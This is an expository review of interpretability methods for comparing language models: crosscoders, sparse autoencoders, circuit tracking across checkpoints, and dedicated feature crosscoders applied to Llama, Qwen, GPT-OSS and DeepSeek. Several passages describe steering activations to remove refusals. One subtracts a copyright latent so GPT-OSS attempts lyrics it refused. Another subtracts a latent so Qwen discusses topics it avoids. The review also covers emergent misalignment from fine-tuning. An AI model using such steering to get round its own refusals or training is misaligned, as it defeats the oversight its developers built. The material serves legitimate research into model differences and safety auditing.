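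OpenAI's 2025 work on emergent misalignment instead used an SAE for the model before fine-tuning. According to Kassem's team, the OpenAI researchers recorded each latent's activity in both models, calculated the difference, and searched the roughly 1,000 latents that had changed most for ones that controlled the misbehaviour. The latents that did represented *personas*, kinds of character that a model can write as. Their directions already existed in the original model but became reliably active only after fine-tuning.

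This is probably the clearest example of fine-tuning giving an old feature a new use, and it plausibly explains why learning to give bad medical advice might lead to harmful behaviour elsewhere. The model may give such advice by writing as an untrustworthy character, who also behaves badly on other subjects. However, the method could hardly have found anything except old features, because its dictionary came from the old model. It also relied on knowing which behaviour to look for. When other researchers ranked the latents of a base-model SAE for Gemma 2 2B in a similar way, but without filtering them by their effect on behaviour, they found nothing they could interpret.

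### A language model that learns to see

Adding vision to a language model is a much larger change than teaching it a false fact, so it is a better place to look for new features. Batra and colleagues compared three language models with versions that also accept images: LLaVA-MORE (built on Llama 3.1 8B), PaliGemma 2 (on Gemma 2 2B) and InternVL3.5-2B (on Qwen3 1.7B). For each pair, they continued training the language model's SAE on the newer model's activations, using 50,000 image-question pairs.

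They trained only on the text tokens, which pick up information about the image from the image tokens but still resemble the activations the old dictionary was made for. Training on image tokens rotated the latents much more, which would have made every comparison harder to interpret.

The team's rule for altered latents combines a large rotation with a response to visual input. To find those involved in spatial reasoning, the researchers looked for latents that were active more often on questions about where things are. They then replaced the questions with neutral ones and kept only the latents that stayed active, which removes those that merely respond to words such as "left". Finally, they deleted one latent's direction at a time from the text tokens in every layer and measured the change in accuracy. In PaliGemma 2, the results depended heavily on which of these filters they used:

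| How the team chose the latents | Spatial questions (points) | General image questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| More active on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| Also active with neutral wording | −14.6 | −24.4 |
| More active on spatial questions and altered | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| All three filters | −12.3 | −0.1 |

The full procedure picks out latents that matter for spatial questions and for little else. The best latents in the other two models gave similar results, with average losses of 10.1 points for ten latents in LLaVA-MORE and 14.6 points for eight in InternVL3.5-2B. The team also trained an SAE for LLaVA-MORE from scratch, with no link to the language model's dictionary. Deleting its ten most promising spatial latents had no effect on accuracy. This is good evidence that comparing a model with its predecessor can find internal structure that studying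 the new model alone would miss.

This result is weaker evidence that the latents are new. The filter excludes any latent that kept its direction, so it misses any old spatial feature that the model now applies to images without rotating it. The second and third rows suggest that such features matter. Deleting latents regardless of rotation damaged spatial reasoning the most, but it also damaged everything else. Much of the model's ability to answer questions about images may depend on general features inherited from the language model, with a smaller set of altered features for particular jobs. The deletions could also have broken the model.

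Batra's team also tried to find out when the spatial features appeared. They deleted the same ten directions from a checkpoint of PaliGemma 2 saved before the model had learned to follow instructions. Its score fell by an average of 3.2 points, compared with 12.3 for the later checkpoint, and for two of the directions, deletion slightly improved the score. The researchers conclude that the model mostly acquired these features during multimodal training rather than inheriting them from the language model.

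But the earlier checkpoint could already process images, so the experiment doesn't directly test the text-only model. The ten directions were also selected for having the largest effects in the later checkpoint, so their effects would usually be smaller anywhere else. If a feature's direction had changed between checkpoints, deleting the later direction would have had little effect on the earlier model even if the feature was there. The results do suggest that instruction training made the model rely more on these directions.

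### Does fine-tuning mostly redirect existing features?

Many researchers believe that fine-tuning mainly strengthens, weakens or redirects what a model already has, and studies of circuits in fine-tuned models often support this. Minder and colleagues note that conclusive evidence is still lacking. Their own counts seem to support the idea, since their BatchTopK crosscoder had 62,373 shared latents and only 134 exclusive to the chat model. But crosscoders are biased towards shared latents, so the true proportion of new features could be higher. Even the shared latents often differ between the models. Only 61% had a cosine above 0.9 between their two decoder vectors, which leaves about 24,000 whose directions differ noticeably.

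A more serious problem is that each tool is biased towards one answer. An ordinary crosscoder makes reused features look new, whereas the predecessor's SAE and a tied crosscoder with a high weight favour old features. Agreement between tools with different biases is therefore stronger evidence than any single count. The best example is refusal, where the crosscoder found several latents that look specific to Gemma's chat model, but the tied crosscoder linked similar latents to refusals in the base model. Kissane's steering experiments, which used no dictionary, also showed that the refusal direction already worked in some pretrained models.

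Steering the original model isn't enough to show that it already used a direction, even though the method seems to avoid relying on the dictionaries. Kassem's team used steering to argue that emergent misalignment draws on an ability that was present but normally inactive. In the team's own false-fact experiments, the original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake, but it endorsed the claim when the researchers added the latent from the fine-tuned model. The original model can hardly have held this belief already, because the researchers invented it for the fine-tuning. Its later layers could evidently respond to the latent's direction, perhaps because that direction combines familiar concepts such as baking and high temperatures, but this doesn't mean the model ever produced the direction by itself.

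Replacing whole layers hints at how old and new parts work together. Researchers replaced layers of the base Gemma 2 2B with those of its chat version, a few at a time. With half of them replaced, the model followed instructions but kept the base model's blunt style. When asked who had trained it, it answered OpenAI and identified itself as ChatGPT. Presumably the chat layers supplied the idea of being a chatbot, and the base layers filled in the chatbot mentioned most often in their training data. The model correctly named Gemma and Google only once the replacement had reached layers 20 to 25. Information about the model's identity therefore seems to be located well above the middle layer that most of these crosscoders examine, so their counts would probably miss it.

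How fine-tuning changes a model's internal structure also depends on the training method. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* compares six methods for training a model on human preferences, using three small models that could already follow instructions. Two of the methods, PPO and SimPO, left the models' representations largely unchanged. KTO and GRPO made it easier to read from the activations which of two answers people would prefer. DPO rotated shared features and ORPO weakened them, and in two of the three models both methods made preferences harder to read.

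These comparisons are rough. Some used SAEs trained on only 200,000 tokens, a thousandth of what the Delta-Crosscoder used, and ORPO had badly damaged one of the models, lowering its score on a standard chat test from 6.33 to 2.12. But if methods with the same purpose and much the same data can preserve, rotate or weaken features, fine-tuning may not affect features in any consistent way. The case for redirection is good for refusal and emergent misalignment. Redirection is plausible but unmeasured for chat training as a whole, and it is still an open question for a model that has gained vision.

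## Tracking features and circuits through training

Comparing two models can show that they differ, but not when or how the difference arose. Suppose a refusal latent has a relative decoder norm near 1, so that only the newer model seems to use it. If the developer saved checkpoints during training, a researcher can find the interval in which the latent appeared. The checkpoints also show whether it appeared at full strength, grew from a weaker feature, or rotated away from an older feature's direction.

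Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can make one rotating feature look like an old feature replaced by a new one. For example, a direction that turns by 18 degrees between neighbouring checkpoints is perpendicular to its starting direction after five steps, so the cosine between the first and last directions is 0. The cosines between neighbours are all 0.95, which suggests a single feature that moved.

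### Crosscoders with many checkpoints

Researchers follow a latent through training by using a crosscoder that gives each latent one decoder vector per checkpoint. The latent has a single value z on each token, shared by all checkpoints, so it is the same latent throughout. The length of each decoder vector indicates how strongly that checkpoint represents the latent.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) introduced this use of crosscoders in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. They studied the 160-million- and 6.9-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of open models with 154 public checkpoints each. For each version, they chose 32 checkpoints, including all 20 from the first 10,000 of 143,000 training steps, and trained crosscoders on a middle layer.

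Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some were already active in the randomly initialised network, dipped around step 128, recovered and slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000, about 0.7% of the way through training. In this second group, some latents appeared abruptly and others took much longer to reach full strength. Most of the group lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints, which means nearly to the end, since 21 of the 32 checkpoints date from step 1,000 or later.

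Latents' decoder vectors also rotated sharply around step 1,000, ending up nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions, and rotated more slowly afterwards. Comparing checkpoints from before and after that step would therefore give low cosine similarities for almost every latent, so a low value would be little evidence about any particular concept.

These dates depend on decoder length, so a faint early feature could seem to appear late if its decoder vector is shrunk to zero. Ge's team used a penalty that levels off for strong latents but still shrinks weak ones. As a check, they trained linear classifiers to predict from one checkpoint's activations whether a latent was active. The classifiers' error had an average correlation of −0.87 with decoder length, so a short decoder vector usually means that the information is hard to read from that checkpoint. The dates are still better evidence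 of when a feature became strong than of when it first began to form.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared only two or three checkpoints at a time, but measured which latents mattered for a task. They studied subject–verb agreement in three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. For Pythia, they chose checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, then levelled off.

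For each checkpoint, the team estimated a latent's *indirect effect*, which is how much setting it to zero would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total:

share at checkpoint t = |effect at t| / Σ |effect|

A latent that detects the ending "-ans" had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, while a latent for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Since z is the same at every checkpoint, a latent's effect can change only if its decoder vector changes or the later layers respond to it differently. The measure can therefore detect a new use of an old feature, which decoder length alone would miss. A share doesn't give the absolute size of an effect, so the team first selected latents with large effects.

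Many of the most important latents were specific to either the 4-billion-token or the 286-billion-token checkpoint, even though accuracy was about the same at both. BLOOM changed in a similar way. Its early checkpoints had separate latents for some grammatical roles in particular languages, and later ones had more latents that covered several languages. Between 55 billion and 341 billion tokens, the overlap between languages written in Latin script grew considerably while accuracy stayed similar. Someone comparing only two checkpoints might describe the multilingual latents as new concepts, although some probably combined concepts that the model already had in each language.

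*The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) also found that features for particular subjects appear at distinct points in training and at distinct model sizes, using ordinary SAEs.

### When the output lags behind the activations

Researchers often date an ability by when the model starts giving correct answers. That date can be late because training also has to shape the *readout*, the model's last matrix, which turns the final activation into a score for every possible next token. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pythia 1B at step 1,000. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model scores "is" above "are", but applying the final checkpoint's readout to the same activation scores "are" higher.

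To study the readout directly, He's team adapted the crosscoder. They fitted one dictionary to the readout weights for every token at 32 checkpoints, which requires no text or activations. They did this for three Pythia models and OLMo 2 7B. In Pythia, the readout reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. That window includes step 1,000, where Ge's team found the sharp change in directions at the middle layers.

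He and colleagues also trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. Faster readout learning made correct answers appear sooner after the information became available, but had little effect on the final loss. A newer model could therefore show an ability earlier in training than its predecessor simply because its developer changed a learning rate.

### How researchers find a circuit

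Researchers who only list features can miss a new circuit that connects existing ones. A new feature can also feed into a computation that was already there. To study the computation itself, researchers look for circuits, usually made of MLPs and *attention heads*. Each attention layer has several heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens.

A common test case is *indirect object identification*. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". *Activation patching* finds the heads that this answer depends on in three runs:

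1. Run the normal prompt and save every activation.
2. Run a corrupted prompt in which Mary gives the drink, so that the answer becomes "John".
3. Run the normal prompt again, but replace one head's activation with its activation from the corrupted run.

Suppose "Mary" leads "John" by 3 points on the normal prompt. If the replacement cuts the lead to 1, that head carries information that affects the answer. If the lead stays at 3, the head may be irrelevant, or other heads may be compensating for it. Researchers can also do the reverse, restoring one normal activation in the corrupted run to see how much of the lead returns.

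Patching every connection separately is slow in a large model. *Attribution* methods estimate the effects from gradients instead:

change in m ≈ (a_corrupted − a_normal) · ∂m/∂a

Here a is an activation and m is the correct answer's lead. The researchers keep the connections with the largest estimated effects and then corrupt the rest. If the model still answers correctly, the circuit is *faithful* to its behaviour on that task.

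### Early findings about circuits in training

The best-known early result concerns *induction heads*, which continue repeated sequences. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and "A" appears again, they raise the score of "B". Barez and colleagues report that a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues found that these heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. The models' ability to learn from earlier text improved sharply over the same period.

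Olsson's team then changed the architecture so that, from the start of training, models had the information about the previous token that the circuit needs. One-layer models acquired an ability they otherwise never developed, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This is stronger evidence than comes from removing the heads from a finished model, because it shows that making the circuit easier to form changes when the ability appears.

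When induction seems to emerge also depends on whether researchers look for heads or features (latents). *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found that induction heads emerged in most Pythia models soon after 2 billion tokens. But in Pythia 6.9B, Ge and colleagues found that most induction latents appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, or roughly 21 to 210 billion tokens. Perhaps the heads first copy in a general way, and the model later learns features for particular kinds of repetition. A researcher who saw only the late latents might mistake them for a new mechanism.

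Work on fine-tuned models also suggested that they reuse existing mechanisms. Prakash and colleagues examined circuits in fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters in 2024, and *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites that study as evidence that fine-tuning reinforces existing mechanisms.

### The same algorithm with different heads

Tigges and colleagues followed circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, across 300 billion tokens of training. In Pythia 160M, they found that an algorithm can stay the same while the parts of the model that carry it out change.

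At the end of training, this model identified the indirect object in three stages. Induction heads supplied information about the repeated name, which is the subject of the sentence. S-inhibition heads used this information to steer the next heads away from that name. Finally, name-mover heads copied the other name to the output, while copy-suppression heads lowered the score of the repeated one.

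Head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly lost this role at about 30 billion. A researcher who naively compared checkpoints at 20 and 40 billion tokens would find a name-mover missing and count any replacement as a new component. They might conclude that the model had learned a different way to do the task.

To test whether the algorithm had changed, the team measured how much each stage relied on the expected types of head. They disabled those heads and divided the effect by the effect of disabling every head that could have contributed. This score stayed generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name-movers and copy-suppression heads together. It didn't shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles. The algorithm evidently persisted, although scores at these levels don't rule out other processes that the test wasn't designed to find.

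In the same model, the heads that found the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11", also changed. Head 9 in layer 5 was the main one until late in training, when it lost this behaviour just as it grew stronger in head 0 of layer 11. Ge's crosscoder for this model examined the output of layer 6. A comparison at that layer could show the next-item information disappearing, even though the model might now be computing it in its last layer. Performance stayed stable, but the evidence for continuity is weaker here because Tigges's team tested only the indirect-object algorithm for persistence.

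The same head can also change function during training. Barez and colleagues describe induction heads that turned into "function vector" heads, which help a model perform a task demonstrated by a few examples. A comparison that only checked which heads were active could miss this change.

### How much circuits vary by chance

Even two circuits from the same model can look quite different. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task. They used words of different frequencies and repeated each extraction three times with new samples. They measured the overlap between circuits A and B as the number of shared connections divided by the number found in either:

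J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For words of the same frequency, the average overlap between repeated extractions was 0.80 in the smallest model but 0.39 in the largest, which has 1.4 billion parameters. Changing the word frequency lowered the overlap by only another 0.01 to 0.03. An overlap of 0.4 between a predecessor's circuit and a newer model's would therefore be hard to interpret without first repeating the extraction within each model.

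The differences between these circuits had little functional importance. Adding connections found for only one word frequency helped with other frequencies 81% to 97% as much as it helped with that one. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small models to use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference, so the method can find separate mechanisms when they exist.

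Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection from each selected head, including connections that the search didn't select. Bayat Makou's team found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A comparison of two models should therefore keep only the selected connections. Where the architectures match, it should also test whether each model's circuit works in the other.

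Heads in one model have no natural counterparts in a model with a different architecture. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of code models, points out that circuit discovery handles one behaviour in one model at a time. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that, in three models with about a billion parameters, circuits for tasks with several parts differed across architectures.

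Simple circuits appeared at more consistent times. In all three of those models, induction and previous-token circuits formed within the first 0.3% to 2% of training tokens. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) likewise found that previous-token heads emerged at similar checkpoints in copies of Pythia 14M trained from different random seeds.

### Attribution graphs

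An *attribution graph* connects features rather than attention heads. It relies on *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. Its nodes are transcoder latents, and each edge gives the direct influence of one latent on another for a particular prompt. Researchers can compare two models' graphs by what the nodes represent, but the comparison then depends on how the nodes are labeled.

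*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used these graphs to compare five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task began "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to anticipate the noun. Only the 14B model reliably produced "an" where needed, and the two smallest always chose "a".

In the 14B model, latents for "accountant" were active before the article and promoted "an" through other latents. The 4B and 8B models had similar latents but often activated too few of them. Multiplying the activations of these latents by five made the correct "an" much more likely on prompts the models had got wrong. The graphs show that the larger model has a stronger and more reliable version of a mechanism the smaller models already had, although a benchmark would wrongly suggest a new ability.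 The same mistake is possible when comparing successive releases rather than models of different sizes.

Hu and colleagues built graphs for only the computation that changed. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to reason at length, and trained a sparse *transcoder adapter* T at each layer so that

MLP_old(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_new(x)

The combined model used the newer model's attention layers, the older model's MLPs, and the adapters. It typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gained through fine-tuning. Without the adapters, it behaved much more like the older model, so the changes to the MLPs were essential.

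In a sample of adapter latents, only about 8% related directly to reasoning behaviour, while about 37% responded to technical content and 48% to general language. The researchers used attribution graphs to trace hesitation words such as "wait" to about 5,600 latents, or 2.4% of the total. Removing these from the adapter cut response length by over half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks.

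Adapter latents are more direct evidence of a changed computation than a list of exclusive latents, because each one represents something that the newer MLPs do differently. The concepts aren't necessarily new, since an adapter latent may respond to a representation that the older model already had. The method also takes the newer attention layers as given, so it can't explain what changed in them.

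### Limits of the evidence

Most of this research concerns small models and simple tasks. The largest models in the crosscoder studies above have about 7 billion parameters, and the largest in Tigges's circuit comparisons have 2.8 billion. Agreement, copying and identifying names are convenient tasks to study because researchers know the right answer and can construct a corrupted prompt. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms, so the stability they found may not extend to those tasks.

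Researchers can date a change more precisely by using more checkpoints, but the memory and computing a crosscoder needs grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. Researchers also usually choose what to measure after seeing the finished model. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all demonstrations of internal changes preceding new behaviour are retrospective, which makes them weak evidence that anyone could have predicted the behaviour.

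Outside researchers don't have the checkpoints for closed models, so they can't tell whether a reported feature appeared suddenly, grew over time or replaced an earlier one. A developer can compare its own checkpoints, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

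## Experiments comparing separately trained models

When a developer trains a new model from scratch, no series of checkpoints connects it to its predecessor, and researchers can't rely on subtraction or on the old SAE. Jiralerspong and Bricken published the fullest study of this case in February 2026. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B with an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. Neither pair is a predecessor and its successor, but a new generation with a new architecture would pose the same technical problems. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* also compares two kinds of network, but leaves the meaning of its latents to later work.

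### Pairing up the activations

Before training a crosscoder, researchers have to match up the two models' tokens. One tokenizer may keep "unlocking" whole, for example, while the other splits it into "unlock" and "ing". Jiralerspong and Bricken's procedure goes through both token sequences from left to right. Because "unlocking" and "unlock" differ, it extends the shorter side by one token. Both sides now contain the same text, so the procedure pairs the activation at "unlocking" with the one at "ing". It discards the activation at "unlock". The researchers hope that attention has already brought the meaning of the whole word into the activation at the last token.

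The procedure aligned 99.2% of 1,000 sample texts for one pair of models and 99.1% for the other. Most failures were chats containing emoji, curly quotation marks or other unusual characters. The procedure also skips special tokens, and this may matter more than the failures. The skipped tokens presumably include the markers between a user's message and the model's answer, where Minder's team found much of the effect of Gemma's chat-specific latents. A comparison that skips these markers could miss part of what leads to a refusal.

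The researchers then chose a middle layer from each model. For the second pair, these were layer 12 of GPT-OSS and layer 16 of the DeepSeek model. If the layers match badly, a feature can look exclusive to one model when the other computes it a few layers later. A measure such as CKA could help to find a better match.

The two models' activations need to be similar in size because the training loss adds up squared errors. If one model's activations are ten times as long as the other's, the same proportional error counts a hundred times as much for that model, and the crosscoder will mostly describe it. Jiralerspong and Bricken rescaled both models' activations to the same median length, √((d₁ + d₂)/2), where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of entries in each model's activations. For GPT-OSS (2,880 entries) and the DeepSeek model (4,096 entries), this length is about 59.

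They also excluded from the loss any activation whose norm was more than twice the median in its batch. Some of Qwen's activations had norms ten times the median, especially at the first token of a text, and would have dominated training. Because of this exclusion, the crosscoder learns nothing about features that appear only at those tokens.

### Latents reserved for each model

Ordinary crosscoders favour shared latents when room in the dictionary is short. Jiralerspong and Bricken's *dedicated feature crosscoder* (DFC) counters this by dividing the dictionary into three parts before training. One part (S) is shared, one (O) belongs to the older model and one (N) to the newer:

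ĥ_old = Σ z d_old, summed over the latents in S and O

ĥ_new = Σ z d_new, summed over the latents in S and N

A latent in N reads only the newer model's activation, and its decoder vector for the older model is fixed at zero. The training loss is

‖h_old − ĥ_old‖² + ‖h_new − ĥ_new‖² + α L_aux

where L_aux revives unused latents by training them to rebuild whatever error remains, and α is 0.03. BatchTopK keeps an average of 200 latents active at a time. Errors in rebuilding the older model's activation have no influence on the latents in N, so training can't turn them into shared latents. In the main experiments, the dictionary had 131,072 latents, with 5% of them (6,554) reserved for each model.

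In an ordinary crosscoder, a relative decoder norm of 1 is a result of training, though it can be misleading, whereas in a DFC the researcher imposes it on thousands of latents in advance. Training will probably put most of those latents to use even if the models hardly differ. The number of exclusive latents is therefore a very poor measure of how different two models are, and showing that any one latent is exclusive requires other evidence.

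One possible safeguard is a control that runs the method where there is nothing to find. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes over time, trains a second, "null" crosscoder on conditions with no systematic difference. It relies on the real crosscoder only if it has at least twice as many condition-specific latents as the null. A DFC could use the same kind of control, but it would need a different criterion because the researcher sets the number of reserved latents.

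### A test with known answers

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tried the DFC on synthetic activations. They represented 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space. The two artificial models shared 1,946 concepts, and each had 51 of its own. To imitate a difference in architecture, they passed the second model's concepts through a random linear map and added a constant. They trained on 800 million pairs of activations and counted a concept as found if a decoder vector's cosine similarity with it was above 0.8.

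Over five runs, the DFC found more of the 102 exclusive concepts than either an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably the case in real models. It also usually produced more false positives, which were reserved latents that represented shared concepts or matched no concept.

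The synthetic models were probably easier to align than real ones, because a single linear map related all of their shared concepts exactly. When concepts correspond only loosely, a crosscoder is more likely to classify a poor match as a difference. Researchers also don't know how many latents to reserve in a real comparison, where too few would leave out real differences and too many would leave room for shared concepts.

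### Scoring whether a latent is exclusive

Jiralerspong and Bricken checked how well the DFC's shared latents translate between the models before interpreting the reserved ones. Without using the crosscoder, they found directions in Llama that made it hallucinate or act "evil" or "sycophantic". They translated each direction into Qwen by taking the ten shared latents whose Llama vectors were closest to it and averaging those latents' Qwen vectors, weighted by cosine similarity. Steering Qwen with the translated directions produced similar behaviour, although no latent closely matched any of the three original directions (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38). The shared latents are evidently aligned well enough to carry over some broad traits, but the test didn't measure how well they work for rare or narrow features.

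For the reserved latents, they devised an *exclusivity score*, which doesn't depend on the crosscoder's own alignment:

1. Train a stitching map that converts one model's activations into the other's.
2. Use the map to translate the latent's decoder vector into the other model.
3. Steer the first model with the original vector and the second with the translation, at strengths from 0 to 10, on three open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
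4. Have a language model, Claude Opus 4.1, rate the similarity of the two effects from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical).
5. Subtract the rating from 6, so that a score of 5 means the effect didn't transfer.

The researchers scored only latents that were interpretable and had a clear steering effect. The DFC's reserved latents tended to score near the maximum. The ordinary crosscoder's most one-sided latents split into two groups, with many scoring 1. Shared latents had nearly the same distribution in both crosscoders, so the DFC seems to isolate directions that are harder to transfer.

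But a direction that is hard to transfer needn't represent anything new. One latent with a score of 5 made Llama write about floating islands, whereas its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen's training data surely covered floating islands, so the translation probably failed. A random sample of other latents with perfect scores included hiking trails and severe winter weather for Llama, and leap years and the web framework Django for Qwen. Both models very likely represent all four topics.

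The stitching map may cause some of these failures. Because it is trained to minimise average error, it tends to translate common directions well and rare ones badly, so a rare feature can score as exclusive even if both models have it. The published formula for translating a decoder vector also adds the map's constant term. The constant is needed to translate a whole activation, but it should cancel for a direction, which is a difference between two activations. If the code follows the formula, every translated vector also pushes the second model in the same irrelevant direction. In three of the five published examples, the steered Qwen ends up repeating sentences about "the user", whatever the latent's subject. A constant push could cause this, though Qwen may break down that way under any strong steering.

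Jiralerspong and Bricken call the score an imperfect proxy and note that it depends on the prompts, the map and the AI judge. They checked the judge's ratings by hand in 25 cases. A high score means that one particular linear map failed to carry over a latent's effect, which is useful for ranking candidates but isn't enough to call a feature new.

### What the two comparisons found

For both pairs of models, the researchers trained DFCs on 100 million aligned pairs of activations, half from web text and half from conversations with chatbots. Claude then labelled the latents and flagged those that seemed related to harmful content or behaviour. The researchers steered the models with the most promising ones.

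The researchers named one of the latents reserved for Qwen "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Its automatic label describes text about human rights, dissent and persecution in China, so the name refers to the effect of steering with it. Qwen normally declines to discuss the events of June 1989 in Tiananmen Square. It described the protests and their suppression by the army when the researchers subtracted the latent's direction, and defended the government's actions when they added it. Qwen also brought up the Communist Party when they added the direction and asked about controversies in other countries, which suggests that the latent isn't a general propaganda feature. Other latents reserved for Qwen concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to developing countries.

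Llama's reserved latents included one for American exceptionalism. Adding its direction turned balanced answers into assertions of American superiority, and at high strengths Llama described the United States when asked to describe Italy. Subtracting the direction had no clear effect. These results are good evidence that the direction can produce such claims, but not that Llama's ordinary answers depend on it.

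In the second comparison, GPT-OSS had a reserved latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material. Subtracting its direction made the model attempt song lyrics it would otherwise refuse to provide, although it mostly invented them and its writing became less coherent. Adding the direction made it refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Another latent made GPT-OSS identify itself as ChatGPT, but it did so reliably only once the text had started to break down.

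The DeepSeek model also had a CCP alignment latent. Anthropic presents this as confirmation that the method can consistently identify similar behaviours across models. The DeepSeek model was compared with a different model, but it is closely related to the first model in which the latent was found, which makes the confirmation weaker. DeepSeek made it by distillation, training Qwen3 8B on the outputs of its larger R1 model.

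Earlier work on topics that language models avoid had led the researchers to expect ideological differences, so finding them shows that the method can recover a suspected difference. The copyright latent was the only surprise, which makes it better evidence that the method can find differences the researchers didn't suspect. However, it is a single case, and anyone could have confirmed the difference by asking both models for lyrics.

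### The cost of false alarms

Most of the reserved latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, 9,262 were active and interpretable. Claude flagged 602 of these, and the researchers highlighted five of the flagged latents (about one in 120) that had clear meanings and steering effects. In the second comparison, they highlighted three of 461 flagged latents.

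Many of the flagged latents came in pairs. Llama and Qwen each had reserved latents for hacking, violence, sexual content, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety training, yet the models refused similar requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may implement the same behaviour through different mechanisms, or that the crosscoder may have failed to align the two versions of a concept. The second possibility resembles latent decoupling, and the experiment does not rule it out. However, the researchers found no counterpart to either political latent, CCP or American, among the other model's reserved latents.

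The researchers accept the false alarms because, for safety work, missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. This is reasonable for a first screening. They used a modest amount of computing, about a day on three graphics processors to collect activations and a day on one to train each crosscoder. Each comparison also took some 500,000 queries to Claude. A developer could reasonably investigate a few hundred flagged latents before releasing a major model.

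The argument is weaker for the later stages. The researchers propose using steering to filter out false alarms. This can remove latents that have no effect, but a reserved latent that represents a shared concept may still steer the model well, so the test won't detect that error. Only a test of exclusivity could, and the available score has the problems described above.

Flagging also brings back some dependence on what people already know to look for. The instructions to Claude list familiar harms, such as discrimination, censorship, deception and dangerous content, and then a general category for anything else concerning. Claude might easily pass over a latent for flattery if its label were "enthusiastic agreement", and then nobody would read it even though the DFC had found it.

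### Do the same latents appear again?

To test stability, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen. Three reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and differed only in their random seeds, while the other two reserved 1% and 3%.

| Subject of the latent | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | found | found | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
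| American exceptionalism | found | found | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Chinese lending abroad | not found | found | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong | not found | not found | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan | not found | not found | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Falun Gong | not found | not found | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | not found | not found | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| South China Sea | not found | not found | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

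The paper reports these results both for the three runs with 5% reserved and for all five runs. American exceptionalism and the narrower Chinese topics each appeared in two of the three runs. Across all five, American exceptionalism appeared in four and the narrower Chinese topics in two or three. The five runs used partitions of different sizes, and a smaller partition has less room for narrow topics, so the runs aren't simple repetitions.

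Anthropic describes the findings as "reasonably consistent", citing the totals for the two broadest latents, but the other latents are much less consistent. The paper's examples come from the most productive run, which yielded nine of the politically relevant latents that the researchers catalogued. The other two runs at 5% yielded three and four, so a single repeat of the experiment would probably yield fewer than nine.

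Even the broad matches involve some judgement. The label for the 3% run's American exceptionalism latent refers to political rhetoric and strong claims about American politics and achievements. One version of the CCP latent covers authoritarian governments in general, especially communist ones. Kassem and colleagues describe DFCs as isolating large and stable differences between independently trained models. On this evidence, that description fits the CCP latent much better than the others.

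### What the other model may still know

Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that a reserved latent is evidence about how a model represents a concept, but doesn't show that the other model lacks it. They claim only that Qwen has a distinct direction for CCP alignment with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. Llama can presumably still describe or imitate the party's positions by combining several other features.

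The same caution would apply to a new generation. The method also does not show whether a developer trained a behaviour deliberately or it came from the data by accident. To check more directly whether the older model lacks a concept, researchers could train a linear classifier to detect it in that model's activations, much as Ge's team did with Pythia's checkpoints.

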